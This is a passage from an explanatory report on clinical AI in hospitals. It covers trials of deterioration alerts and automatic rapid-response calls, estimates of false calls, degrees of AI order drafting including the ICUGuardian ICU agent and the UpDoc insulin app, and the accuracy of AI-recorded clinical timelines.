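
### What randomised trials found

Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis tested two of the four routes on the same eight medical wards. In *A trial of a real‐time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), researchers sent alerts to the charge nurse's pager on four randomly chosen wards and hid them on the other four. The charge nurse was instructed to assess the patient and phone the physician, or to call the rapid response team if the patient was already clearly worse.

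The alerts identified sick patients, who were almost nine times as likely to die as those without alerts, but sending the alerts to the nurse made no detectable difference. Among patients with alerts, 11% died on wards where the nurse received the alerts and 10% on wards where the nurse did not. The researchers did not check whether the nurses phoned the physicians, so the alerts may have failed because the nurses did not pass them on.

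The hospital next sent alerts directly to the rapid response nurse, who had no other clinical duties and was expected to respond within 20 minutes. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 571 patients, whom a computer assigned at random to have their alerts sent or hidden. Of the patients whose alerts were sent, 7.3% died, compared with 7.7% of the others. Transfers to intensive care were also almost equal, at 17.8% and 18.2%. But patients whose alerts were sent went home sooner, after an average of 8.4 days instead of 9.4.

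This trial was far too small to detect an effect like the one in New Jersey, so it does not contradict that result. An 18% reduction in the odds of death would have meant about four fewer deaths among the 286 alerted patients, and random variation could easily mask a difference that small. The same staff also treated both groups, so anything they learned from alerted patients could have helped the others.

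The strongest randomised evidence comes from showing a score to nurses and prescribers together. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested a score based on patterns in nurses' charting. A nurse who is worried about a patient tends to record more observations and notes than the rules require, often before the vital signs become clearly abnormal. The software turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, but does not page anyone.

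The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units either to show the icon or to continue as usual, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. NEJM Clinician reports death rates of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. These rates are much lower than New Jersey's because the trial included patients at every level of risk and excluded those with do-not-resuscitate orders.

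Rossetti and colleagues recorded only each patient's first serious event, so a patient who moved to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer. The icon made such transfers about 25% more likely, which could have taken some deaths out of the count. Based on the crude numbers, this appears to explain at most part of the fall in deaths. There were about 1.8 more transfers and 4 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays, so deaths would have fallen even if every additional transferred patient had died.

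Because the researchers assigned units at random, a general improvement in care is unlikely to explain the result. But the trial cannot show whether paging the team would have worked better or worse than the icon. The extra transfers also require beds, and Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for the website JournalFeed, advised hospitals to expand intensive care capacity before adopting such a score.

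### Evidence from comparisons without randomisation

A regression discontinuity study compares patients who score just above the alert threshold with those who score just below it. The two groups should be similar except that only the higher scores trigger an alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* applied this method to the Epic index on the four wards where an alert started a shared routine for nurses and physicians. The main analysis covered 963 patients. At the threshold, the alert reduced the risk of a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points, though the data were compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 0.8 to 20.1 points.

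In that study, fewer team calls therefore counted as a success, whereas the New Jersey programme aimed to increase them. Both results can be right, because a nurse and a physician who assess a patient together may solve the problem without the team, while an alert to the team leads to more visits. The study's method provides little evidence about patients far above the threshold, who may need the team most, and its main outcome did not include deaths.

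Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, sent the software's alerts to a remote nurse instead of directly to the ward. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) covers the system's introduction at 19 hospitals in California. The software recalculated a score every hour and produced about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Kaiser did not show the results on hospital staff's screens because it wanted to limit alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop responding after too many alarms.

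The remote nurse reviewed the chart and contacted a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and called the physician. The physician could then start treatment, arrange a transfer or ask for palliative care advice. The software gave up to 12 hours' warning, which left time for these steps. A process involving this many people would work poorly for a sudden collapse.

Within 30 days of an alert, 15.8% of patients died at hospitals with the programme, compared with 20.4% of similar patients at hospitals still waiting for it or in the year before it began. The adjusted risk of death was 16% lower with the programme. Patients who never triggered an alert did no worse, so the programme probably did not save some patients by taking attention from others.

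Escobar and colleagues could not identify what staff had done differently. Vital-sign measurements, treatments and decisions about resuscitation were similar with and without the programme. The researchers say a broader change in hospital culture could explain the improvement.

The New Jersey figures imply that the risk of death fell by about 14%, close to Kaiser's 16%, although New Jersey paged the team directly and Kaiser had a nurse screen every alert. The comparison is inexact because New Jersey counted deaths in hospital and Kaiser counted deaths within 30 days. Still, the similar results suggest that an organised response with staff free to attend may matter more than whether a nurse screens the alerts first.

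In a study of 2,740 patients on four units at Mount Sinai in New York, Matthew Levin and colleagues (2024) sent alerts to nurses and physicians or to the rapid response team. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports that patients whose alerts were sent were 43% more likely to have their care escalated and significantly less likely to die within 30 days. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and they stopped the study early because of the pandemic. Because alerts could go to either group, the overall result does not show which route helped.

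### When the software activates the team by itself

From August 2016, software at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul called the rapid response team, instead of only notifying staff, whenever a ward patient's Modified Early Warning Score, calculated from five vital signs, reached 7. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* (Na, Ko and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median delay between the first abnormal sign and the call fell from 60 minutes to 34. Among the high-scoring patients the team managed, hospital mortality fell from 38.5% to 27.2%.

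Hospitals would expect automation to shorten the delay, but the fall in mortality is harder to interpret because the study included only patients whom the team saw. Suppose a team sees 100 patients and 38 die. If the software adds 30 less severely ill patients, 3 of whom die, mortality drops from 38% to 32% even though the team has prevented no additional deaths. In Seoul, the median score at the time of the call did fall, from 8 to 7, after calls became automatic. Na and colleagues adjusted for several differences between the groups and still found 27% lower odds of death, but adjustment may not remove this problem completely.

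The New Jersey and Kaiser studies largely avoid this problem because they counted everyone above the threshold, whether or not the team came. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, went further and counted every patient admitted to two ward areas of a British hospital. After monitors began to relay abnormal vital signs to the team, notifications rose from 405 to 524 and deaths fell from 173 to 147 (from 8.1% of patients to 6.5%).

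*Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)* (Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues, 2022) compared two periods in Riyadh. Ward nurses first calculated scores and called the team themselves, and later a wireless network sent readings and scores to the team. Resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days. Both studies compared one period with another, so other changes over time could have contributed.

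### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these studies compared the results of sending the same signal to two different recipients. They compared each route with no alert or with the hospital's old routine. Barnes-Jewish tested alerts to the charge nurse and to the response team on the same wards, but in different years and with different methods of assigning patients. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether a hospital that already alerts its nurses would save more patients by paging the team instead.

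Ribeiro, Sgorbissa and colleagues (2022), in *Automated documentation of vital parameters in wards using portable stations*, planned a randomised comparison of automatic and manual calls in São Paulo, with one set of three wards using the new system and another set using the old one. With only one set per system, any existing difference between the wards could be mistaken for an effect of the software.

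A better trial would keep the score and threshold the same, randomly assign many wards to different alert recipients, and count deaths among all patients who cross the threshold. Detecting a difference as large as the one in New Jersey would require about 2,400 high-risk patients on each route, plus more to account for similarities between patients on the same ward. The difference between two active routes is probably smaller, so the trial would need still more patients. Only a large hospital group could run such a trial, but RWJBarnabas found 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals.

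### How many false calls to expect

A hospital can estimate its false calls from three numbers. Prevalence is the share of patients who will deteriorate in a given period. Sensitivity is the share of those patients whom the score flags. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it correctly leaves alone. For N patients:

True calls = N × prevalence × sensitivity

False calls = N × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

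*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) gives realistic values for sensitivity and specificity. The study compared six scores across 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the north-eastern United States, and defined deterioration as death on the ward or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. At a threshold of 54, the Epic index had a sensitivity of 24.2% and a specificity of 98.4%. The study's figures imply that the prevalence of deterioration was about 1.1%.

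In a hospital that checks each of its 300 ward patients once a day, about 3.3 will deteriorate, and the index will flag 3.3 × 0.242 = 0.8 of them. It will also flag 296.7 × 0.016 = 4.7 of the other 296.7 patients. The team therefore gets between five and six calls a day, with about six false calls for every correct one. The index misses 2.5 of the patients who deteriorate.

The same calculation for other scores and thresholds gives the following results.

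| Score and threshold | True calls a day | False calls a day | False calls per true call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic index, 54 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 6 |
| Epic index, 41 | 1.7 | 25 | 15 |
| National Early Warning Score, 7 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4 |
| eCART, 97 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 3 |

Lowering the Epic threshold from 54 to 41 doubles the true calls but produces five times as many false ones. With the illustrative values used earlier, calling at once is worthwhile if at least one call in eleven is right. A threshold of 54 meets that standard but 41 does not. New Jersey's threshold of 60 should produce fewer false calls than 54 but miss more patients.

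Two of the researchers have a financial interest in eCART, the commercial AI score that performed best. That interest does not explain why the original National Early Warning Score, which is free and needs no computer, also beat the Epic index, so a hospital that wants to call the team automatically may not need AI to decide when.

The daily estimate is rough because the software checks patients far more than once a day. Each extra check is another chance to cross the threshold, but a patient who remains above it should not trigger a new call each time if the hospital suppresses repeats. Counting each hospital stay once avoids this problem. At a threshold of 54, the index flagged 37,996 stays in the study, and 29,029 of them involved no deterioration. That is about 17 falsely flagged stays a day across the seven hospitals over four years and eight months.

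Some of those flags may still have been useful, because a call counts as false when the team treats the patient successfully on the ward and the patient avoids intensive care. But a true call adds little if staff already know the patient is in trouble, and Edelson and colleagues could not tell how often staff already knew. Warnings may also come late. At a threshold of 54, the Epic index gave a median warning of one hour, counting missed patients as zero, compared with eight hours for the National Early Warning Score at a threshold of 7.

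### What automatic calls cost the team and the bedside nurse

In Seoul, the median team intervention lasted about an hour. At that rate, the calls in the example would take five to six hours of the team's time each day with a threshold of 54, and about 27 hours with a threshold of 41, which is too much for one team. Many of those visits would involve little treatment. After Seoul automated its calls, the team gave only advice in 37.5% of them, up from 13.4%.

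The benefits at Kaiser may depend on staffing that other hospitals lack. Kaiser's rapid response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients. If a hospital has to pull its team from intensive care, each false activation leaves very sick patients with fewer staff. Escobar and colleagues also doubt that many hospitals could use remote nurses as Kaiser did, spreading their cost across 21 hospitals.

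Mount Sinai later chose a simpler arrangement for its stepdown units, which provide a level of care between intensive care and an ordinary ward. Each day, intensive care physicians visit the 15 patients with the highest scores. This sets the workload in advance, but someone must still call for help if a patient deteriorates between visits.

Sending alerts directly to the response team spares the ward some alarms, but it can move alarm fatigue to the team. Escobar and colleagues describe an earlier study in which excessive alerts from an automated National Early Warning Score frustrated clinicians. Frontline nurses largely ignored the score, and deaths did not fall. A response team that comes to expect six false calls for each true one might also slow down, and if the alerts go only to the team, nobody else will notice the delay.

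The bedside nurse often knows things that are not in the chart. A low oxygen reading may come from a loose probe, or a patient with a modest score may have become confused in the past ten minutes. In Seoul, ward staff could see a coloured score but did not receive the alert that summoned the team. A hospital can avoid this by paging the nurse and the team at the same time, so the nurse can go to the patient and tell the team what the score has missed.

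Nurses might also stop calling because they expect the software to do it. Kollef and colleagues found no sign of this. Ward staff made their own calls for 19.9% of alerted patients and 16.5% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But the same nurses cared for both groups, so if they had come to rely on the software, they would have called less often for everyone, and the comparison would not have shown it.

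Fewer calls from nurses would be dangerous because the software misses many patients who deteriorate. At a threshold of 54, the Epic index flagged only 54% of them over their whole stay. A score built on nurses' charting would also lose its signal if nurses charted less because they relied on it to detect deterioration.

A hospital can look for this by counting how often nurses call the team before the software does, starting several months before automatic paging begins. If those calls become less frequent but deteriorations do not, nurses may be waiting for the software. The hospital should also tell nurses in advance what they still have to do after an agent calls the team.

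## Drafting protocols, orders and treatment steps

A wrong treatment order usually does more harm than an unnecessary team call, so software that drafts treatment needs tighter permissions than software that calls a team. The risk depends largely on what happens to a draft that nobody approves or rejects.

### Four degrees of drafting

| Form of the draft | Who signs | If nobody answers | How the default pushes the clinician |
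|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested plan in text | Nobody signs the plan; a clinician writes and signs any order | Nothing happens | Towards the options that the plan mentions |
| Pended order | An authorised clinician, for this patient | The order has no effect | Towards signing it unchanged, because editing takes longer |
| Order that takes effect unless someone stops it | Someone approves the arrangement in advance; nobody signs for this patient | Treatment starts | Towards letting it run, because only an objection takes effort |
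| Step under a standing protocol | Someone with authority approves the protocol in advance; nobody signs before the step | The nurse or software carries out the step | Towards following the protocol, because a nurse who departs from it has to explain why |

The person who finds the mistakes in a pended order may not be the person who signs it. Wells and Park open their report with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who looks for errors in AI-generated orders and suggests corrections. If a physician signs assuming the nurse has checked everything, and the nurse assumes the physician will, the order gets less scrutiny than either thinks.

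Letting an order take effect unless someone stops it is a form of later review, except that a clinician has a short time to refuse the order first. That chance to refuse may make it look like prior approval. Suppose an agent drafts 100 orders, 90 of them correct. Clinicians answer 80% of the drafts in time. Of those, they sign all the correct ones and catch 90% of the wrong ones.

| Arrangement | Right orders that take effect | Wrong orders that take effect |
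|---|---|---|
| Pended order | 72 | 0.8 |
| Takes effect unless stopped | 90 | 2.8 |
| Pended order, with unanswered drafts sent to a second prescriber who always answers | 90 | 1 |

The first two rows differ by the 20 drafts that nobody answered, of which 18 were right and 2 were wrong. Letting those drafts take effect is better than letting them lapse only if their accuracy exceeds the earlier threshold, c/(B + c), where B is the full benefit of a right order and c is the harm of a wrong one. Unanswered drafts may be less accurate than drafts overall, since clinicians are slowest to answer when the ward is busy or the case is hard.

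The arrangement in the third row is better than the one in the second because someone looks at every draft. Before letting orders run by default, a hospital should find out whether it can get an answer from someone else.

### A sepsis flag and a dialysis patient

A standing protocol can push staff towards treatment even when software has not drafted any orders or treatment steps. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) recounts an incident from a few years earlier at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse who was helping in the emergency department, was listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Following the protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and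 start intravenous fluids.

When Hart examined the woman, he found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the usual large dose of fluid could collect in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted on the fluids because of the sepsis alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume.

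Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), based on Associated Press reporting, gives a different ending, in which the physician intervened and the patient received a slow infusion of fluids. The two versions may be compatible, because dopamine is also given as a slow infusion and the patient avoided the large, fast dose in both. Neither account reports whether she had sepsis or how she fared afterwards. The hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on a specific case, but that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

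One nurse's account cannot show how often this happens, but it does show how an alert can turn into an instruction. The flag indicated that the woman might have sepsis. It left out her kidney failure, and the likelihood of sepsis does not determine how much fluid a patient can tolerate. The protocol supplied a treatment. As the charge nurse applied it, it made no exception for a dialysis patient and did not require a physician to decide before the fluids started. Although each looked reasonable on its own, the flag and the protocol together had the effect of an order that no physician had written for this patient.

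A hospital could class its sepsis flag as "inform only" and still have a system that in effect starts treatment, if policy requires staff to treat when the flag appears. To classify an alert correctly, the hospital has to look at what its policies require staff to do next. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, but policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians and that decisions remain with care teams. Both statements can be true, because a nurse may be free to decide about treatment but still have to leave another patient to answer the alert.

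Refusing is also easier for some nurses than for others. Hart had worked at the hospital for 14 years by the time of the article, and a physician happened to be close enough to hear. National Nurses United, the largest American nursing union, has campaigned to protect nurses from discipline when they disregard automated advice, according to Euronews.

### What changes when an agent writes the order

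A pended order is safer in two ways than a flag joined to a protocol that lets nurses start treatment by themselves. If an agent had drafted the fluid order for Hart's patient and sent it to a physician for approval, the physician would have been involved by design instead of by overhearing an argument. The agent could also have searched the record for a kidney diagnosis or an abnormal blood result before proposing a volume.

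But the woman had only just arrived. If the hospital had no earlier record of her dialysis, the agent would have drafted the standard dose, and the draft would have looked more trustworthy than the protocol because it included her name, weight and blood pressure. A physician in another room might have signed it. Hart would then have had to refuse a physician's order for this patient, which is harder than questioning a general rule.

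Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) describes a similar danger, in which software recommends fluids and an antibiotic without accounting for the patient's kidney failure, which could make the advice fatal. The article adds that users can learn a fixed system's blind spots and allow for them, but may not notice new ones in an agent that keeps changing. If an agent has always identified dialysis patients, staff will stop looking for them, and an update that breaks this check could go unnoticed until a patient is harmed.

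Orders should have a separate section for bedside facts. For a fluid bolus, the agent could ask the nurse whether the patient has a dialysis catheter, swollen legs or trouble breathing when lying flat, and the system could block signing until the nurse answers. This would take perhaps half a minute and give the prescriber the nurse's knowledge before the decision, when it is most useful.

### An agent that drafts its own monitoring plan

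Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, tested a system that goes well beyond a single flag. ICUGuardian is a group of five language-model agents for intensive care. A clinician tells it in ordinary language what to watch for, and it then works in four steps:

1. One agent drafts a monitoring plan from the clinician's instructions, the patient's data and a library of 12 guidelines and related publications. The plan lists signs of deterioration and the conditions that would suggest a need for treatment.
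2. Every hour, a second agent updates a running record of the patient's condition.
3. A third agent compares that record with the plan and proposes alerts. Fixed rules then block repeat alerts about the same problem unless it has got worse or come back.
4. Every 12 hours, a fourth agent writes a summary of the patient's course.

The fifth agent answers clinicians' questions. ICUGuardian does not write treatment orders, so its output is closest to a suggested plan in text.

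The plan is the weak point in this design because the same agent drafts and checks it, and the workflow has no step for a clinician to approve it. The system then locks the plan for the rest of the stay. Locking keeps the agent on its original task, but it also preserves any mistakes in the plan, and the model may miss the same mistakes on review that it missed when drafting. A hospital could fix this with little extra work by having a clinician sign the plan at the start and again whenever the goals of care change.

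The researchers tested the system by replaying the records of 100 intensive care stays from three American databases, hour by hour, while hiding later events from it. Of the 442 reference events they counted, 61 were the start of a major treatment (drugs to raise blood pressure, a ventilator, continuous dialysis or blood products) and 381 were signs of deterioration. The table compares ICUGuardian with a single agent that used the same language model but lacked the structured memory, the division of work and the rules against repeat alerts.

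| Type of event | Number | ICUGuardian: detected | ICUGuardian: alerts per detected event | Single agent: detected | Single agent: alerts per detected event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a major treatment | 61 | 78.7% | 5.6 | 41.0% | 35 |
| Organ dysfunction, judged from several measurements | 175 | 71.4% | 2.6 | 13.1% | 10 |
| One vital sign or laboratory result crossing a limit | 206 | 97.6% | 1.2 | 78.2% | 7.3 |

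Older methods and other language models also performed worse overall. Rules and machine-learning models anticipated between 23% and 49% of the treatments, and the best of the five single agents anticipated 62%. A simple threshold rule found more cases of organ dysfunction than ICUGuardian (84.6%), but it produced 45 alerts for each one. Anticipating treatment is a harder test of judgement than detecting organ dysfunction, which is defined by formulas that use the same record the software reads, so success at detecting it mostly reflects careful tracking of recorded values.

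Treatment alerts also accounted for most of the false alerts. Of the 271 alerts that a patient might need a treatment, 195 (72%) did not match an eligible treatment event. Some of these may have been early or late instead of wrong. For 128 of the 195, staff never started the treatment during the recorded stay, although 83 of those 128 coincided with a relevant abnormality, such as low blood pressure. The other 45, about one in six of all the treatment alerts, had neither a treatment nor an abnormality to support them. If each alert had come with a pended order, clinicians would have had to reject or ignore many more orders than they signed.

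ICUGuardian missed 13 treatments. In seven of these cases, it had recorded the relevant problem but assessed the patient as not yet meeting the treatment criteria. For example, it detected that one patient's blood was not clotting properly but raised no alert for a plasma transfusion because nobody had documented active bleeding. A clinician at the bedside might have known about bleeding that was not yet in the record.

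### How physicians rated ICUGuardian

Three intensive care physicians reviewed 46 of the alerts. For each, they compared the alert time with the time staff started treatment, without knowing which was which. They judged 82.6% of the alert times appropriate. The alerts came a median of 4.8 hours before treatment, so some patients might have been treated earlier.

This review covered only alerts with a matching treatment in the record, so it provides no ratings of the 128 alerts that no treatment followed, which are the most likely to lead to unnecessary care. Hiding the source of each time was good practice, but it also removed a pressure clinicians would feel on a real ward, where they would know that the software had already recommended treatment.

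The physicians also put 207 questions of their own to the system. They rated 93.7% of its answers usable and flagged five (2.4%) over safety concerns, compared with 8.2% for the single agent with the same model. However, one physician considered 79% of the answers directly usable, and another only 19%.

In a separate test, an AI grader found serious failures, such as invented facts or unsafe recommendations, in 7.4% of ICUGuardian's answers. The two tests used different questions and definitions, so this result does not prove that the physicians missed errors. Hospitals should not treat 97.6% as a fixed measure of safety, because the result depends heavily on who checks the answers and what they look for.

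Because no patient received care from ICUGuardian, the test could not show whether earlier alerts would have changed treatment, or whether that treatment would have helped. The researchers also favoured stays that contained the events they wanted to study, so alerts in an ordinary unit would probably be wrong more often. The replay left out free-text notes and anything staff saw but did not record, so it could not test the kind of mistake Hart caught.

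### A language model in front of a fixed protocol

UpDoc, an insulin app for adults with type 2 diabetes, divides the work very differently. A clinician sets the plan, and the software may only apply it. This makes the app a useful example of software that carries out treatment steps under instructions a clinician has approved in advance. However, patients use it mostly at home, so it provides no evidence about emergencies.

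The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025. According to the summary attached to the clearance letter, the clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for changing the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by typing or speaking. The software calculates the next dose "based solely on a treatment protocol defined by the prescribing healthcare provider". Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, a single adjustment cannot exceed 20%.

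If the patient reports a symptom that the protocol does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Locking is a sensible default for slow changes to insulin at home. On a ward, stopping can also be dangerous, so an inpatient agent should stop and page someone when its protocol does not cover a situation.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc requires later updates to keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic", which means that the same inputs must always produce the same dose. The summary does not mention a language model. The claim that the device has one comes from UpDoc (2026), which announced in June that it had obtained clearance for the first medical software to use language models that talk to patients. The law firm Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* links the announcement to the December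 clearance and explains that the language model handles the conversation while a locked algorithm sets the dose. Despite its title, Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that the announcement might concern a newer clearance.

In September, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. The article also states that no device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way. This seems to contradict UpDoc's claim, since *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA's definition of generative AI covers models that produce text. The FDA may regard UpDoc as a dose calculator and its conversation as a way of entering data, or the version the agency reviewed may have had no language model. The public documents do not show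 whether either explanation is correct.

UpDoc tested the software and its usability but did no clinical testing for the clearance, so the clearance is not evidence that a language model can choose treatment safely. Innolitics traces the product to a Stanford trial of a voice-based insulin assistant, but the trial ended in 2022, more than a year before UpDoc publicly described its use of language models.

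Fixed dosing rules still leave a serious risk that the language model will extract or pass on the wrong facts, according to Innolitics. If a patient mentions feeling shaky during the night, a possible sign of low blood sugar, and the model records no symptoms, the protocol will correctly calculate a dose from the wrong information. Innolitics reports that the FDA's August discussion paper treats advice on adjusting long-acting insulin as high-consequence, even though it is only information.

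Hospitals already use similar calculations under tighter clinician control. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for Glucommander describes software that applies fixed rules to a patient's glucose readings and recommends an insulin dose or infusion rate. The clinician may accept, change or ignore the recommendation and gives every dose by hand. A hospital can therefore use software that calculates predictably without letting it act on the results, particularly when a nurse is already at the bedside.

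### Speed and completeness against missing context

The case for drafting is strongest when treatment depends on many details and delay is harmful. Suchi Saria, who researches AI at Johns Hopkins University and runs the clinical AI company Bayesian Health, calls for software that identifies when to act, what to do and for whom (NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care*). Her company stands to benefit from this, but ICUGuardian's results give the idea some support. Its version with an organised memory kept track of several organs over days far better than a similar model without one. Tired clinicians also have trouble remembering what has changed since the previous day.

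Software can also find facts that people overlook. A Stanford physician reported that a tool for answering questions about medical records had found critical information buried in a cancer patient's chart, which helped a team reach a diagnosis. This is a single anecdote, but it is relevant to the Hart case because an agent might find a mention of dialysis that people had missed in a long record. The risk of missing context is therefore a reason to combine the chart with the bedside examination, rather than to assume that nurses always know more.

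Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, is harder to fix with more data. A clinician who starts with a complete sepsis order set may adjust the fluid volume without asking whether the patient has sepsis. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, list anchoring among the risks of diagnostic agents, along with settling on a diagnosis too early. For treatment agents, they warn of wrong doses, missed contraindications and too little attention to what the patient wants. They recommend that a clinician approve every treatment recommendation before it reaches the patient. Their article is a viewpoint with invented scenarios, so it does not measure how often these errors occur.

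Having the clinician enter a working diagnosis before the draft appears can reduce anchoring. This takes a few seconds and lets the hospital compare the clinician's diagnosis with the agent's proposal. It would be a poor choice during a cardiac arrest, when staff already agree on the problem and need the next step quickly.

Treatment targets can also skew an agent's decisions. An agent trying to raise a patient's blood pressure can measure its progress every few minutes, while fluid collecting in the lungs may not appear in the record for hours, so the blood pressure reading dominates the decision. Some patients should not be treated to the target at all. Glucommander's instructions, for example, exclude patients expected to live less than 48 hours, presumably because tight blood sugar control no longer helps them.

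Research methods can reinforce this pressure. Yang and colleagues counted an alert as correct if staff later started the treatment, which assumes the treatment was needed. An alert that led a physician to examine the patient and rightly decide against treatment would have counted as false. In a fairer test of a drafting agent, independent clinicians would judge what treatment, if any, each patient should have received, and researchers would measure harm from both overtreatment and delay.

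Neither ICUGuardian's replay nor the clearance of the two insulin products shows that patients do better when software drafts their orders. Until a hospital has such evidence for a particular product, it can match the degree of drafting to the damage that a wrong draft could do:

- **Uncertain diagnoses** call for a suggested plan in text that lists at least one alternative and the facts that would change the recommendation.
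- **Drugs and fluids** call for a pended order that expires after a set time. If nobody answers, the system should page a second prescriber. It should be as easy to reject the draft, with a reason, as to sign it.
- **Repeat blood tests** and similar low-risk steps could take effect unless someone stops them, provided that the hospital limits how many an agent can order for one patient.
- **Steps under a standing protocol** need a list of patients whom the protocol excludes, a bedside check for those exclusions, and a named physician whom the nurse can call. A nurse who objects should be able to pause the step until that physician has decided.

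## Recording the clinical timeline

Once a team has arrived and started treatment, someone has to record what happened. An agent doing this job can harm the patient, even though recording looks safer than giving drugs, because the next clinician relies on the timeline to decide what to do. If the timeline leaves out a dose of a sedative, the patient may get a second one, and if it shows a dose that nobody gave, the patient may go without. The same entries later become evidence of who did what, so a mistake can also put the blame on the wrong person.

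### How software builds an entry

Suppose a ward patient's heart stops and an agent keeps the timeline. Its work has six steps:

1. Capture. Microphones pick up speech, and the software separates the voices, which *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (2026) calls speaker diarization. The agent also collects data from the monitor, the defibrillator and the infusion pumps.
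2. Identifying events. "Give one milligram of epinephrine" is an instruction, while "epi's in" reports a dose. An agent that confuses them will record a drug that is still in the syringe.
3. Assigning times. Each device has its own clock, and people often mention an event some time after it happened.
4. Drafting. A language model turns the events into an entry. *For the record* (2026), a review of voice technology, separates this from transcription. A transcript only has to match what people said, but a record requires judgement about what matters and what to leave out.
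5. Attestation. A clinician who was present confirms that the entry is true.
6. Correction. Someone finds a mistake later and amends the entry.

Existing products cover parts of this process. *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Pennic, 2026) describes a product launched in September that lets nurses search the chart by voice and fills in separate fields of the bedside record.

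The first step is harder with nurses than with physicians, because nurses do much of their work without speaking. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, said in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026) that nurses would need training to "speak everything". He added that in a child's room the software also has to distinguish the patient from family.

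### Three times for every event

Every event on a timeline has a time when it happened, when a person or device detected it, and when someone wrote it down. A patient's blood pressure might drop at 02:00, a cuff might measure it at 02:30, and the nurse might chart it at 02:50. The detection time matters most for judging the response, because the nurse could not have acted on the drop before 02:30. If the timeline shows only 02:00, the nurse will appear to have taken 30 minutes longer to respond than they did.

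Electronic records stamp the time of writing automatically, so it is often the most precise of the three times, though also the least useful. A junior doctor quoted in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* (2026) said that notes from a ward round might not be finished until the afternoon. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) reported longer delays in 14 American emergency departments. Depending on the group and period, clinicians there completed their notes an average of 19 to 28 hours after deciding where the patient should go next.

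Device clocks cause a different problem. Suppose a hospital aims to start antibiotics within an hour of suspecting sepsis. A physician records the suspicion at 14:02 by the record system's clock, which is correct. The infusion pump starts the antibiotic at 14:58 by its own clock, which is six minutes slow. The nurse writes a note at 15:20 and remembers starting the drug at about three o'clock.

| Source of the antibiotic's start time | Time | Minutes after 14:02 | Within the hour? |
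|---|---|---|---|
| Pump, uncorrected | 14:58 | 56 | Yes |
| Nurse's memory | 15:00 | 58 | Yes |
| Pump, corrected by six minutes | 15:04 | 62 | No |
| Time of writing | 15:20 | 78 | No |

The times from the pump and the nurse appear to confirm each other, but both are too early. Two extra minutes probably make no difference to the patient, but they turn a success into a failure in the hospital's figures, and someone may ask the nurse to explain it.

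An agent could notice the problem by comparing the time on a message with the time it arrived. The pump's message was stamped 14:58 but reached the record system at 15:04. One gap like this could come from a wrong clock or a network delay, but if every message from that pump arrives six minutes "late", the clock is the more likely cause. The agent should then flag the difference and keep the original time beside any correction. Setting all the hospital's devices from one central clock would be simpler, but the hospital would still need to check that they stay synchronized.

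### How accurate resuscitation records are

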